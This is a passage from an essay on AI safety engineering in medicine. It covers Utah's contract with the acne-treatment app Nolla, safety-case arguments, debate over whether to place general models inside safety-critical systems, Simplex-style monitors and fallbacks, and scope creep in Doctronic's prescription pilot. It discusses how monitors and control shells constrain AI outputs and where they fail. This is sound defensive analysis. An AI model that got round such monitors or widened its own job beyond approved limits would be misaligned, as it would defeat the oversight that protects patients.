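The contract adds limits that can't be built into the software. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla, runs for twelve months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. All parties must approve any change to the proposal in a signed document. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs, which gives it a financial reason to stay within the agreed limits. The state also declares in the agreement that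 it is not endorsing the technology. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so it is an open question whether the app needs approval as a medical device.

### An argument for each part

A safety case can show which parts of such a system depend on the AI model. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, arguments that support them, and evidence for the arguments. They propose reusable templates for such arguments about AI systems.

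For a system like Nolla's, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for adults with mild or moderate acne. That would rest on at least three smaller claims:

- Every treatment on the list is low-risk for these patients. The evidence is ordinary medical research.
- The system can't issue anything that isn't on the list. Engineers can show this by checking a short program.
- The system refers patients to a doctor when their condition is too severe or isn't acne. The evidence has to come from testing the model.

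Only the last claim depends on how the model behaves. Lee and colleagues point out that a company often builds its product on a model that another company owns and may update without notice. After an update, the evidence for the first two claims would still hold, but the company that built the product would have to test referrals again. With a chatbot that gives free-text medical advice, nearly every claim would depend on the model, so an update could undermine the evidence for all of those claims.

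There may also be no agreed right answer to test against. Lee and colleagues note that developers often argue in such cases that the system is no worse than existing practice, although nobody may have formally assessed that practice. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often two clinicians agree, and whether the disagreements with the system were matters of taste or missed diagnoses.

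Writing the argument down makes such gaps easier to see, but the assumptions can still be false, as OpenAI found with its own safety case in September 2026.

### Should a general model be inside at all?

Dobbe thinks it may be more logical for many safety-critical uses to avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models that engineers can analyse. He objects to taking a large model as given and adding software to filter its outputs. Under commercial pressure, developers often patch a problem with another layer of software when they should reconsider the design, and a shell could become one more such layer. Dai and colleagues quote the researcher Missy Cummings, who takes the even stricter view that generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems".

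Dai and colleagues share some of this concern but argue instead that the more freedom a system has to act, the more formal structure it needs around it. The model should only propose actions, and a separate set of rules should decide which go ahead. The model's freedom should grow only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a planned response, and a named person who takes charge if something goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that a powerful model can contribute to a safe system even if nobody has verified the model itself.

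Dobbe allows that a system might tolerate a model's unsafe outputs if the rest of the design stops them from leading to harm. A Simplex monitor does that. Unlike the filters he criticises, it is derived from the hazard and kept far simpler than the model. The remaining disagreement is about how often engineers can build such a monitor.

Where they can, a shell is a good answer to Dobbe's worry about complexity. The 12-metre rule for the car holds for a controller of any size. A simpler model might still trigger the fallback less often and would be easier to repair. But a more general one might handle unusual situations better, so engineers would have to compare the two on the actual job.

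Where they can't, Dobbe's case is stronger, although a narrow model solves only part of the problem. Developers can define its task and measure its errors, as they did for face-matching tools in policing. But a model that only summarises patients' notes can still leave out an allergy, and its narrowness doesn't make the omission easier for a monitor to detect. For such work, the only real safeguard may be a person who checks each output and has the time and information to do so properly.

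### The pressure to widen the job

Limiting a general system to a narrow job gives up some of its benefits. Nolla's app can't help patients with severe acne, who may need treatment most, and in the first stage it saves physicians little work because they have to approve everything. A company that has paid for a general system and a safety review has a strong incentive to add another task.

An earlier pilot in Utah shows how this can happen. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic's founders hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. By March, one founder was talking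 to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) about strep throat, recurrent urinary infections and expansion to other states.

Each of these steps may be reasonable, but the shell has to grow with the job. Even for renewals, a critic in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system can't. A list of 192 drugs also contains 18,336 possible pairs, some of them dangerous. An ordinary program can look these up in a table, as long as someone keeps the table correct. Antibiotics add a different hazard, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Checking prescriptions one at a time can't detect that harm, since each prescription may be justified by itself.

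Utah is also widening its programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three new pilots in October, including Nolla's, that could eventually provide medication or care plans without human review. In November, the state's AI office published a draft law that would sort clinical AI by how much a clinician checks before the system acts. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that "meaningful review" would mean that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot meets that definition.

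The draft's categories would help regulators notice when a system no longer has a person checking its work. They would be less useful for noticing that its job has grown, because a system that prescribes two creams could fall into the same category as one that prescribes 200 drugs. The signed approval required by Nolla's agreement is better suited to that problem, because it lets the state repeat the hazard analysis before each addition and check whether the list, the sensors and the fallback still fit the new job.
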